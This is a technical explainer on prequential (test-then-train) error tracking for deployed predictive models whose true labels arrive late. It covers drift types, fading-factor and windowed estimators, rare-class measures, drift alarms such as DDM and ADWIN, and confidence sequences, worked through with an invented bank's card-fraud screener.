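# Test-then-train (prequential) error tracking for deployed AI models whose true labels arrive late

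## What is a test-then-train error record, and what can it tell an operator?

Test-then-train evaluation measures how often a predictive model is wrong while it is in use. Each new case is used first to test the model and only afterwards, if at all, to train it. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, and the running series of error estimates it produces is the model's error record. Operators need this record because conditions change after launch. New kinds of fraud appear and new patients arrive at a hospital, and a test score from before launch does not show how well a fraud screener or triage model performs on them.

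The record depends on true labels, the outcomes or verdicts that determine whether each prediction was right. Researchers working with old data have all their labels from the start, but the operator of a live model may wait weeks for them, and some never arrive.

### The order of the steps

Take an invented bank that uses a model to screen card payments for fraud. A single payment goes through six steps:

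1. The payment arrives, with its amount, merchant, country and time.
2. The model predicts whether it is fraudulent.
3. The bank stores the prediction.
4. The true label arrives, for instance when the cardholder disputes the payment.
5. The bank compares the label with the stored prediction and enters the loss in the record. Under the simplest loss, a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0.
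6. Only now may the model learn from the payment.

Between steps 3 and 4 the payment is a pending case, and from step 4 onwards it is a verified case. Write xᵢ for the inputs of the i-th case, yᵢ for its label, L for the loss, and fᵢ₋₁ for the model as it stood when the case came in. The error after n verified cases is then

Eₙ = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f₀(x₁)) + L(y₂, f₁(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, fₙ₋₁(xₙ))].

The subscript on f matters because a model that learns from every case changes slightly at every step. Eₙ therefore measures the model together with its updating, not any single version. The plain average also gives a payment from last year the same weight as one from this morning, so operators usually restrict the average to a recent window or gradually reduce the weight of older cases.

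Many deployed models are frozen, meaning that they don't learn while in use. For these models, f stays the same throughout, so step 6 drops out and only the "test" half of test-then-train remains. The arithmetic is the same, but the record now describes a single model.

If the bank retrains the model, it matters that step 5 comes before step 6. Suppose the bank retrains every night on the labels that arrived during the day, and a reporting job then runs the new model over the same payments and counts its mistakes. The new model has already been trained on those labels, so a model flexible enough to memorise every payment would show no errors, however many it had made during the day. Scoring the stored prediction avoids this problem because the model made that prediction before it was trained on the label.

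### Dawid's principle

The approach goes back to the British statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it for statistical theory in general in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). "Prequential" blends "predictive" and "sequential", according to the abstract of *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial Dawid gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

Fifteen years later Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, restated the idea as a game with three players: Forecaster, Nature and Statistician. The first two are enough to explain their "weak prequential principle". Each day Forecaster announces a probability of rain, and then Nature reveals whether it rains. The principle requires that any measure of Forecaster's success depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the weather that followed, not on how Forecaster arrived at the forecasts.

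The principle excludes some measures that look natural. Suppose Forecaster works from a full probability model of the coming year. In January, before any of the year's weather is known, the model gives a chance of rain for 1 June. One could later compare that figure with what happens on 1 June. Dawid and Vovk reject the comparison because nobody can recover the January figure from the forecasts that Forecaster issues day by day. The bank's nightly report breaks the principle in a similar way, because it scores predictions that the bank never acted on.

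The simplest measure that qualifies is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of rain on day i, and let xᵢ now be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it does not. The average of xᵢ − pᵢ should shrink towards zero as the number of days grows. A forecaster could pass this test by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, so Dawid and Vovk also apply it to selections of days, as long as the rule for selecting a day uses only what was known beforehand. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

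The forecast probabilities also allow a significance test, which compares the gap between forecast and outcome with the square root of the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the cases. If a crude screener gave each of 10,000 payments in a day a 1% chance of being fraudulent, the forecast total would be 100 frauds and the square root would be just under 10. A total of 130 frauds would exceed the forecast by about three times that amount, which is very unlikely if the 1% forecasts were sound.

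The theorem requires only weak assumptions. If the outcomes follow the probability law that Forecaster uses, the average gap goes to zero with probability 1, whatever that law is. The days need not be independent of one another, and the climate need not be stable. This is an advantage for live payments, which are neither independent nor stable. The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster who did well in the past will do well in the future, because that inference always assumes some continuity in the world.

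### How the record differs from a test set

A fixed test set consists of labelled cases that developers hold back from training and use to score the finished model. Unlike with a live record, every case already has a label, and developers can compare ten candidate models on the same cases in an afternoon and find mistakes before they harm customers. But a test set only samples the past. If thieves invent a new scam in October that the model misses, its score on a test set from the spring won't change, while its error record will get worse as soon as the labels arrive.

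Cross-validation, the usual way to get more out of a limited data set, has a subtler weakness. The analyst splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so no case helps to predict itself. This removes the most obvious reason for an error estimate to be too low. But a payment from March still helps to train the model that scores a payment from May, and the May payment helps to train the model that scores the March one. The tutorial abstract from NeurIPS calls this indirect substitution bias. A prequential record avoids it because the model that scores each case has learned only from earlier cases, as in real use.

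The study of data streams, a branch of machine learning about cases that arrive one after another without end, adopted both the term "prequential" and the practice of testing before training. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) distinguishes a stream of cases that need predictions from a stream of cases paired with their labels, from which the model can learn. The labelled stream always runs at least one step behind, since otherwise there would be nothing to predict. In the paper's example, the model uses one day's midday temperature to predict whether it will rain the next day, so each label arrives a day late.

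This lag between a prediction and the arrival of its true label is called the label delay. It varies widely by subject. The label for a rain forecast arrives in a day, while the label for a builder's forecast that a roof will last twenty years may take all twenty to arrive. Read and Žliobaitė also point out that cases may reach the learning system in a different order from the one in which they occurred, and that the system needs a buffer to hold pending cases when it cannot count on immediate delivery. Much of the field has paid little attention to these practical problems. Read and Žliobaitė complain that many researchers insist streams are everywhere but test their methods only on synthetic data or on old, fixed data sets.

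### What can change under a model

An operator can tell from a rising error record that something has changed, but several different changes can cause the same rise. Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the way outcomes depend on inputs. For example, a text message about a missed parcel used to come from a courier in most cases. Then fraudsters began sending the same message, and now it usually comes from them. A filter trained before the change will misclassify most of these messages as legitimate.

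Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, a doctor who moves from a university town to a seaside resort full of pensioners sees different patients, but a given set of symptoms at a given age is as likely as before to indicate a particular illness. The doctor's error rate may still rise because more of the patients are hard to diagnose.

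Prior shift is a change in P(Y), or how common each class is, while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. For example, more people have flu in January than in July, but flu causes the same symptoms in both months. A cough is also more likely to mean flu in January than in July, so prior shift changes P(Y|X) too and overlaps with concept drift.

Terminology varies between authors. Read and Žliobaitė use "concept drift" for any unforeseeable change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), including all three kinds. They exclude foreseeable changes, such as a warm summer after a cold winter, which they count as part of the concept. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for changes in the relation between inputs and predictions, and calls covariate shift "data drift" and prior shift "label drift". The narrower sense of concept drift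 is more useful to an operator, because it is a change in P(Y|X) that makes what a model has learned untrue.

### A day of card payments

The invented bank handles 10,000 card payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model flags 150 payments, and 80 of those turn out to be fraud.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,830 | 9,850 |
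| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model misses 20 frauds and raises 70 false alarms. That makes 90 mistakes in 10,000 payments, an error of 0.90%.

This figure is nearly useless on its own, because the simple loss counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. A model that never flagged anything would make 100 mistakes a day, an error of 1.00%, and would look almost as good. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank €100 and a false alarm €5. The model's mistakes then cost €2,350 a day, compared with €10,000 for the model that flags nothing. One of Dawid and Vovk's criteria allows for this by adding up the losses from the decisions that the forecasts lead to, using whatever loss the decision-maker cares about.

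The other way to avoid the problem is to keep a separate record for each kind of mistake. Three measures are enough for most purposes, and the example of a smoke alarm illustrates each one.

- Recall is the share of positives that the model flags. For the smoke alarm it is the share of fires that set it off. The bank's model catches 80 of 100 frauds, a recall of 80%.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that the model clears, or the share of evenings without a fire on which the alarm stays silent. The model clears 9,830 of 9,900 legitimate payments, about 99.3%.
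- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, or the share of alarms with a fire behind them. Of the model's 150 flags 80 are right, a precision of 53%.

A specificity of 99.3% is compatible with a precision of only 53% because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so even a 0.7% false alarm rate produces almost as many flags as the frauds do. The three measures also need different labels. The bank needs the true labels of the 150 flagged payments to compute precision. To compute recall, it must also find the 20 frauds among the 9,850 payments that the model cleared, which is much harder.

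### What operators actually have to work with

All the figures above depend on the bank knowing the true label of every payment. Two reviews of the monitoring literature suggest that few operators have such complete labels, and that researchers have been slow to account for this.

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 136 studies, 100 from the formal academic literature and 36 from "gray" sources such as preprints, blogs and tool documentation. Nearly half of the studies describe monitoring that needs no true labels, and fewer describe methods that need every label. Label scarcity appears as a reason for the work more often in the gray literature (8%) than in the academic literature (3%). One explanation the reviewers offer is that academic researchers often assume labels are available.

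Monitoring without labels mostly means watching for changes in the distribution of the model's inputs or outputs. This takes few resources and gives immediate results. The reviewers note, however, that the shifts it detects may not affect the model's performance, whereas methods that track the error rate detect a drop in performance directly but need labels.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the search to approaches that practitioners had built or used and studies of practitioners themselves, and found 94 sources. Changes in the inputs are among the most commonly monitored aspects, while concept drift is the least common, covered by two sources. In the broader 2025 review, concept drift was the second most commonly monitored aspect of model behaviour, after performance. The two reviews categorise their material differently,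 so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap probably reflects how hard it is to observe P(Y|X) in a live system, where somebody has to supply the true labels.

The evidence that production monitoring works is also limited. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

The 2026 review groups together labels that are "delayed, missing, selectively observed, or changed by corrective action". Fifteen sources report this difficulty and eight address some part of it, mainly by using a proxy in place of the label. The reviewers say it is still an open problem how far those proxies can be trusted. They recommend checking the proxies against direct evaluation of sampled cases, both flagged and unflagged.

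The four difficulties each damage the bank's record differently, and delay is the most familiar. Cardholders who find a strange charge on a monthly statement report it weeks after the model cleared the payment, so this evening's record contains hardly any of the fraud the model missed today.

Missing labels distort the record in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose nobody ever notices five of the 20 frauds that the model missed, and the bank counts every undisputed payment as legitimate. The record then shows 15 misses instead of 20. The error falls to 0.85% and recall rises to 84% only because some customers did not check their statements.

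Selective observation occurs when the bank's staff investigate only the payments that the model flagged. They can measure the model's precision exactly, but not its recall. Corrective action can also remove the labels that would have confirmed the model's correct predictions. If the bank blocks the flagged payments, the 80 frauds among them never go through, so no cardholder disputes them. A record that takes its labels from disputes then won't show that the model was right.

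## How is the running error computed, and how quickly should it forget?

We assume for now that every true label arrives immediately. The bank then only has to choose how much weight its record gives to old losses. An average over fewer payments shows a change sooner, but it also moves more when nothing has changed.

### Three estimators

The cumulative mean, Eₙ in the first section, is the sum of all losses so far divided by the number of verified cases. The bank stores only those two numbers to update it.

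A sliding window averages the last W losses and ignores everything older:

E = (1/W) × [sum of the last W losses].

When a new loss arrives, the bank adds it to the sum and subtracts the loss from W cases earlier, so it has to keep all W losses in memory.

The third estimator uses a fading factor α, a number just below 1, and multiplies the weight of every past case by α at each step. The bank keeps a faded sum of losses S and a faded count of cases N, both starting at zero. If L is the new loss, and S′ and N′ are the values before it arrived, then

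S = L + αS′, N = 1 + αN′, error = S/N.

Suppose α = 0.9 and the model gets only the first of three payments wrong. S goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, and N from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71. The error is 0.81/2.71, or 30%, compared with 33% for the plain mean, because the mistake is the oldest case. In a long stream, N levels off near 1/(1−α). Like the cumulative mean, this estimator needs only two stored numbers.

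On a stream that never changes, the choice between the three estimates hardly matters. If the cases are independent and the model's error approaches the Bayes error (the lowest error any model could achieve on those inputs), all three estimates approach it too, although the window must be large and the fading version gets there only approximately. The Hoeffding bound, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives an idea of the speed. After 18,444 cases, the mean of a 0–1 loss lies within one percentage point of its expected value with a probability of at least 95%. That margin is larger than the bank's entire error of 0.90%, but the bound is very loose when mistakes are rare because it has to cover every possible error rate.

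For a model that is still learning, the cumulative mean is too pessimistic. Haug (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, calls prequential evaluation the most common strategy in practice and notes that it gives worse figures than periodic tests on held-out data, because it includes the poor predictions from early training. Windows and fading factors reduce this effect. A frozen model doesn't go through this early phase, so its cumulative mean is fair for as long as conditions stay the same. Once they deteriorate, the mean becomes too optimistic, because months of good results outweigh the recent bad ones.

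### How many cases the average really contains

To choose α, the bank needs to know how much the estimate varies by chance. A single loss has variance v, which equals e(1−e) for a 0–1 loss with error rate e. The plain mean of n independent losses has variance v/n.

In the faded average, once N has settled, a case that is k steps old has a share of (1−α)αᵏ. If the losses are independent, the variance of the average is v times the sum of the squared shares:

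v × (1−α)² × (1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = v × (1−α)²/(1−α²) = v × (1−α)/(1+α).

Setting this equal to v/n gives the effective sample size, n = (1+α)/(1−α), which is the number of cases whose plain average would be as noisy as the faded average. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) derives the same formula and distinguishes it from the memory horizon, 1/(1−α), which is about half as large.

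With α = 0.99, the effective sample size is 199. At the bank's error of 0.90%, the standard error is √(0.009 × 0.991/199), or about 0.67 percentage points. This estimate is useless because 199 payments contain fewer than two mistakes on average. A single mistake raises it by about a full point, and it then decays towards zero. With α = 0.9999, the effective sample size is 19,999, about two days of payments, and the standard error falls to 0.07 points. The bank could then detect a rise from 0.90% to 1.20%, but a rise to 0.95% would be too small to distinguish from noise.

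The bank can also start with a target standard error and calculate α from it. A standard error of 0.05 points requires an effective sample of about 35,700 payments, so α ≈ 0.99994.

Some authors use α for the weight of the new case, so their recommended values need converting to the notation used here. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) recommend 0.01 for two classes of similar size, which is α = 0.99 here. They advise slower forgetting when classes are unbalanced, and the payment figures show why.

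### What a jump in the error looks like

Suppose a year after launch a new scam doubles the screener's error overnight, from 0.90% to 1.80%. The table compares the cumulative mean with a window and a fading factor that are equally noisy.

| | Cumulative mean | Window of 20,000 | Fading, α = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 2 | about 20,000 | 2 |
| Standard error before the jump | 0.005 points | 0.07 points | 0.07 points |
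| Expected estimate after one day | 0.90% | 1.35% | 1.47% |
| Expected estimate after two days | 0.90% | 1.80% | 1.68% |
| Time until half the jump shows | 1 year | 1 day | 0.7 days |

The cumulative mean is by far the most precise of the three estimates, but it measures the average error over the whole history, which no longer matters after the jump. The faded average responds faster than the window at first because it gives the newest cases the most weight. The window catches up when about 80% of the jump is visible and is free of the old error rate after two days, whereas the faded average always retains a trace of it.

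When the error rises slowly and steadily, the faded record and a window with the same effective sample size lag equally, because the average case in each is α/(1−α) steps old, here 9,999. If the error rises by 0.1 points a day, both estimates trail the true error by about 0.1 points.

A window's error can also drop abruptly when old mistakes leave it. If 200 extra mistakes occur in a burst on Monday morning, the two-day window's error drops by a full point on Wednesday morning, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement in the model. The faded average declines smoothly instead.

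In simulations, a standard alarm called the Page–Hinkley test detected an abrupt change in the data in only one of eight combinations of stream and learner when it monitored the cumulative mean error. The combinations paired four synthetic data streams with two kinds of incremental decision tree. The distribution switched after 32,000 cases in three of the streams and after 128,000 in the fourth. With windows of 1,000 to 5,000 cases, or fading factors from 0.9970 to 0.9994, the test detected the change in all eight combinations without a false alarm, apart from a few missed runs in one combination. Detection usually took thousands of cases, and longer windows and slower fading increased the delay.

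Fading seemed to detect changes somewhat faster than windows in these simulations, but some of the advantage probably came from a shorter memory. The effective sample sizes of the fading factors ran from 666 to 3,332, about two-thirds of the corresponding window lengths. Monitoring the ratio of a short-memory estimate to a long-memory one cut the delay to hundreds of cases, but it also led to false alarms and missed changes.

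An operator who doesn't want to fix W in advance can let the data determine it. Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, propose an adaptive window called ADWIN. It grows until the average losses in its older and newer parts differ by a statistically significant amount, then drops the older part. They tested it on the Electricity data set, 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, where a model predicts whether the price will go up or down relative to the previous day's average. The estimate from a window of 100 cases fluctuated wildly, and a window of 10,000 smoothed away most of the movement. ADWIN's estimate was most like that of a window of 1,000. The operator still has to choose a confidence level, which is easier to reason about than a window length.

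### Mistakes that come in clusters

The effective sample size assumes that losses are independent, which is often untrue in card fraud. If a gang tries 40 stolen cards at one online shop within an hour, the screener will probably miss nearly all of the payments or catch nearly all of them, so the 40 losses carry little more information than one.

Let ρ₁ be the correlation between the losses of neighbouring cases, ρ₂ the correlation between losses two cases apart, and so on. The variance of the faded average grows by the factor

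1 + 2 × (αρ₁ + α²ρ₂ + α³ρ₃ + …),

and the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor. Prati and de Faria measured it for two frozen classifiers at α = 0.98, where independent losses would give an effective sample of 99. For predictions of flight delays in the Airlines data set the factor was 1.04, which leaves about 95 cases. On the Electricity data it was 8.8, which leaves only 11.

Part of that 8.8 may be real change in the error rate. Prati and de Faria subtracted a moving average of 1,001 steps before measuring the correlations, but faster drift remains in the figure, and they did not separate this drift from the rest. The effect for an operator is much the same either way, because the estimate scatters about three times as widely as the simple formula predicts. If the bank's losses had the same inflation factor, the standard error at α = 0.9999 would be 0.20 points instead of 0.07.

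Real correlations can persist over hundreds of cases, so the bank would have to measure them over long stretches of its own record. Measuring only ρ₁ and assuming that the correlation decays geometrically can understate the factor. For recall on the Electricity data, this method gives 5.3, while the full sum gives 20.8.

Žliobaitė and colleagues show that, with two classes, dependent labels generally produce dependent mistakes if the model is worse at one class than the other. For example, the payment screener gets 20% of frauds wrong but only 0.7% of legitimate payments, so when frauds arrive in bursts, its mistakes do too.

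### Measures for a rare class

If the screener's recall fell from 80% to 60%, the overall error would rise only from 0.90% to 1.10%. The bank therefore relies on its separate records of recall and specificity, which also need a forgetting rule.

The bank can fade the counts of caught and missed frauds with every payment, or it can update the recall record only when a fraud occurs. The two methods give different results when the amount of fraud changes. Suppose an attack brings 500 frauds on Monday, of which the model catches 450, and on Tuesday it catches 60 of 100. Recall over the two days is 510/600, or 85%, because Monday contributes most of the frauds. Recall over the last 100 frauds is 60%, which better describes the model on Tuesday. Prati and de Faria recommend updating per class for this reason. Per-class updating measures memory in frauds instead of payments, so α = 0.99 now corresponds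 to an effective sample of 199 frauds, or about two ordinary days. At a recall of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points.

An operator who wants a single figure can compare the model with a simple baseline. If p is the model's accuracy and b the baseline's, the score is

(p − b)/(1 − b).

It equals 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and less than 0 for one that does worse. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the screener's 99.10% accuracy shows. The table assumes that frauds are independent.

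| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Screener's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 150 payments a day at random | 97.53% | 0.64 |
| Repeat the last true label | 98.02% | 0.55 |
| Never flag anything | 99.00% | 0.10 |

The first row is Cohen's kappa, which statisticians widely use for unbalanced classes. Its baseline predicts each class as often as the model does, but at random. Bifet and colleagues show how this can make a bad model look good. In their example, 70 of 100 cases are positive, and the model gets 40 of the positives and 25 of the negatives right. Its accuracy is 65% and the random baseline's is 48%, so kappa is a respectable 0.33. Yet always predicting "positive" would have been right 70% of the time. They propose using this majority-class baseline instead, which scores the model at −0.17.

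For the bank, the majority-class baseline never flags anything, so the score of 0.10 means the screener makes 10% fewer mistakes than having no screener. This understates the screener's value because the score, like the plain error, ignores how much more a missed fraud costs than a false alarm.

The "same as last label" baseline matters when labels persist from one case to the next. Electricity prices often move in the same direction for hours, so repeating the previous label is right 85.3% of the time on the Electricity data. When Žliobaitė and colleagues collected 18 published accuracies for adaptive classifiers on that data set, only six beat this baseline, even though it ignores the inputs. Kappa does not reveal the problem, because the repeating rule also gets a positive kappa when labels persist. When one class is rare and labels are independent, the repeating rule is easy to beat.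 In fraud detection, for example, it misses each isolated fraud and then wrongly flags the next case. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kappa and the score against the repeating baseline.

Unlike all these measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold at which the screener flags a payment. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. It stays the same if only the proportion of fraud changes.

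Computing AUC requires sorting cases by score, so two running totals are not enough. Prequential AUC keeps the scores from a sliding window in a sorted tree, so the computer can insert a new score and delete the oldest without sorting everything again. In tests with a window of 1,000 cases, evaluating a decision tree with prequential AUC took less than 1% longer than evaluating it with kappa.

AUC is most useful alongside recall. Suppose the scores of all frauds fall by half but remain above those of legitimate payments. AUC stays at 1, but recall may drop sharply because many frauds no longer reach the threshold. The bank can fix this by lowering the threshold. If AUC falls too, the ranking has deteriorated, and a new threshold won't be enough to fix the screener.

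### When the window contains no fraud

In a window without any fraud, recall becomes 0/0 and has no value. If each case belongs to the rare class with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of such a window is

(1 − p)^W.

If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a window of 100 payments contains no fraud 37% of the time, and a window of 500 contains none only 0.7% of the time. For a type of fraud that affects one payment in 10,000, even a full day's window contains no example 37% of the time, and the bank needs a window of about 46,000 payments to bring that below 1%. A window with a single fraud is hardly better than an empty one, since recall can only be 0% or 100%.

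Bursts make empty windows much more common. Prati and de Faria simulated two rare classes that each made up about 8% of cases but arrived in bursts separated by long gaps. By the formula, fewer than 1% of 60-case windows should lack a given class, but 58% did in the simulation.

Software libraries often replace 0/0 with zero by default. Recall on the bank's dashboard would then drop from 80% to 0% because there had been no fraud for a while. Replacing 0/0 with 100% would instead hide the lack of data. Fading has a similar problem that is harder to notice. When no frauds arrive, the faded counts of caught and missed frauds shrink by the same factor at every step, so recall stays the same. The dashboard shows a flat line, which looks like stability although no new evidence supports it.

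Prati and de Faria's remedy is to report no value for a class without enough recent weight and to publish a list of the classes that have data. For an average over several classes, the operator can leave out a class with no value, count it as zero or withhold the average. Suppose two classes have recalls of 100% and 67%, and a third has an undefined recall. The average is 83% if the third class is left out and 56% if it counts as zero, even though the model is the same. A sensible dashboard for the bank would leave a gap in the recall curve where there is no value and show the number of frauds behind each point, so that staff can tell a recall of 50% based on two frauds from one based on 200.

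### Comparing two models

To find out whether a new learning method is better than its current one, the bank could run both on the same payments and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the payments that exactly one of the two models gets wrong. If the first model alone is wrong on *a* payments and the second alone is wrong on *b*, the test statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*).

On an endless stream, almost any difference eventually becomes significant under this test. Suppose that each day there are 20 payments that only the first model gets wrong and 21 that only the second gets wrong. After d days the statistic is d²/(41d), or d/41. It passes the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 after about five months, even though the models' error rates differ by only one payment in 10,000.

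Bifet and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pairs of random forests, models that combine many randomised decision trees. The forests in each pair used the same algorithm and differed only in the random seed. McNemar's test indicated a difference between them at least 42% of the time, and up to 80% under some set-ups. Two particular forests may well differ slightly in accuracy, so these results aren't necessarily wrong about them. But they are misleading about the algorithm, which is usually what the operator wants to compare.

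Their alternative is k-fold prequential evaluation, which runs several copies of each model in parallel, typically ten. There are three ways of distributing a new case among the copies:

- In the cross-validation version, one randomly chosen copy is tested on the case and the other nine learn from it.
- In the split version, one copy learns from the case and the other nine are tested on it.
- In the bootstrap version, each copy gets a random weight for the case. About 63% of the copies get a positive weight and learn from it, and the rest are tested on it.

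In the prequential form of each version, copies that learn from a case also predict it first. This gives ten accuracies for each method instead of one. The bank can apply Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. The sample size stays at ten, so trivial differences don't become significant just because more payments arrive.

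With the cross-validation or bootstrap version, Wilcoxon's test found a difference between identical algorithms in 10% to 11% of cases. This is still twice the nominal 5%, probably because the copies share much of their training data. When Bifet and colleagues made one model worse by scrambling 5% of its predictions, the test detected the difference in 84% of cases with cross-validation and 80% with the bootstrap, but only 54% with the split version, where each copy trains on a tenth of the data. They recommend the bootstrap because it was nearly as accurate as cross-validation and took about a third less computing time.

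Running ten copies makes sense when the bank is choosing between methods that learn from the stream. If the models are frozen, all ten copies are identical, so the scheme only divides the payments into overlapping or separate groups and cannot measure how much the result depends on the training data.

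## When does a rise in the record show that the model has got worse?

Every error record rises and falls by chance, so the bank needs a rule, called an alarm, for deciding when a rise is too large to be chance. Even a real rise doesn't always mean that the model has got worse, because a change in the amount of fraud can also raise its error. We still assume that labels arrive immediately.

### Two standard alarms

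Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one of the best-known rules, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It works on the cumulative mean error:

1. After n cases, compute the error so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1−p)/n).
2. If p + s is lower than ever before, store the current values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start collecting cases.
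4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, raise the alarm, train a new model on the cases since the warning, and start a new record.

If p + s falls back after a warning, the old model stays in use.

Suppose the bank's screener has run for ten days at a steady error rate of 0.90%. After those 100,000 payments, s is 0.03 percentage points, so if the stored minimum is recent, the alarm level is 0.99%. If the error rate then doubles to 1.80%, p + s should reach that level after about 7,100 payments, or 17 hours. After a year at 0.90%, detecting the same jump takes about 40,500 payments, or four days, because the new payments are averaged with 3.65 million earlier ones.

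DDM also works poorly at the start of a record when mistakes are rare. Its normal approximation needs more than 30 cases, but the screener has a 76% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 payments. If it makes none, p, s and the alarm level are all zero, so the first mistake sets off the alarm. The bank would have to wait for several thousand payments before switching DDM on.

Gama and colleagues designed the rule for models that keep learning, whose error should fall as long as the world is stable. In one of their artificial data sets, all the correct classifications flip after 1,000 cases. A neural network finished with an error of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. DDM barely helped a perceptron, a much simpler model, on the same data. Its error was 12.6% without DDM and 11.5% with it.

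ADWIN, the adaptive window from the previous section, avoids the burden of a long history. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced it with proven limits on its rates of false positives and false negatives. Each new loss triggers the same steps:

1. Add the loss to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older part with n₀ losses and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for many cutting points.
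3. If any gap exceeds a margin, report a change and drop the oldest losses until no gap exceeds it.

With the Hoeffding bound, the margin is

√(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm, and the n inside the logarithm corrects for testing many cuts. The bound is as loose for rare mistakes as it was in the previous section. With δ = 5% and 90 stable days in the window, the doubled error would exceed the margin only after about 13 days. With a margin that uses the observed variance of the losses, this would take about 6,200 payments, less than a day's worth. ADWIN also reacts to improvements, so the bank must check which way the error moved.

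### What repeated checking does to false alarms

A simpler rule would raise the alarm whenever a day's error is significantly above 0.90% at the 5% level, which for 10,000 payments means above about 1.06%. A healthy model has a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold each day. If the days are independent, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once within two weeks, and the bank should expect 18 false alarms a year. Even a threshold of three standard errors has about a 39% chance of giving a false alarm within a year.

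Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, criticizes monitoring practice in general for relying on ordinary tests, which assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. According to Farran, DDM has no guarantee under continuous monitoring, and ADWIN's guarantee covers only a single window, while the number of implicit tests keeps growing as the stream runs.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing on streams of quality scores for language-model output. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one data set and 67% from another. On streams with a real change, 16 in 60 and 10 in 60 of its apparent detections came before the change happened. A method built for continuous checking kept false alarms at 3% and still found 83% to 100% of the changes.

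The traditional fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among all the checks. With daily checks for a year, each check gets 0.014%, and the threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.6 standard errors. In 30-day simulations of alarms on a model's inputs, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the correction removed many false alarms but often made the tests less sensitive.

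If monitoring has no planned end, the share of the allowed false-alarm probability given to each check must keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried halving the share at each check. The number of standard errors required then grows about as fast as the standard error shrinks, so the interval around the estimate never becomes narrow. Making the shares inversely proportional to the square of the check number works better, but the correction still doesn't account for the fact that today's average and tomorrow's contain mostly the same data.

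### Bounds that hold at every check

Confidence sequences solve the problem without dividing up the 5%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true error rate with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each case, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. The bank can therefore check the record as often as it likes and stop at any time.

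A bet shows how this is possible. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the screener's error exceeds 0.90%. Every mistake doubles the gambler's money, and every correct prediction multiplies it by 0.982/0.991. If the error is exactly 0.90%, the expected multiplier is

0.009 × 2 + 0.991 × (0.982/0.991) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the error is lower, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long the game lasts. The bank can therefore raise an alarm at €20 and keep the probability of ever having a false alarm below 5%. If the error is really 1.80% from the start, the gambler should get there after about 850 payments.

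To build a confidence sequence, a statistician runs such bets against every possible error rate at once. The interval contains the rates that the bets have not yet won enough to rule out. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, a formula used in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives an interval just over twice as wide after 10,000 cases.

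### A test for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to test whether a model has become worse by more than an amount that the operator cares about. Let R_ref be the expected loss under the original conditions, R_live the expected loss in use, and ε the tolerated increase. The two hypotheses are

H₀: R_live ≤ R_ref + ε and H₁: R_live > R_ref + ε.

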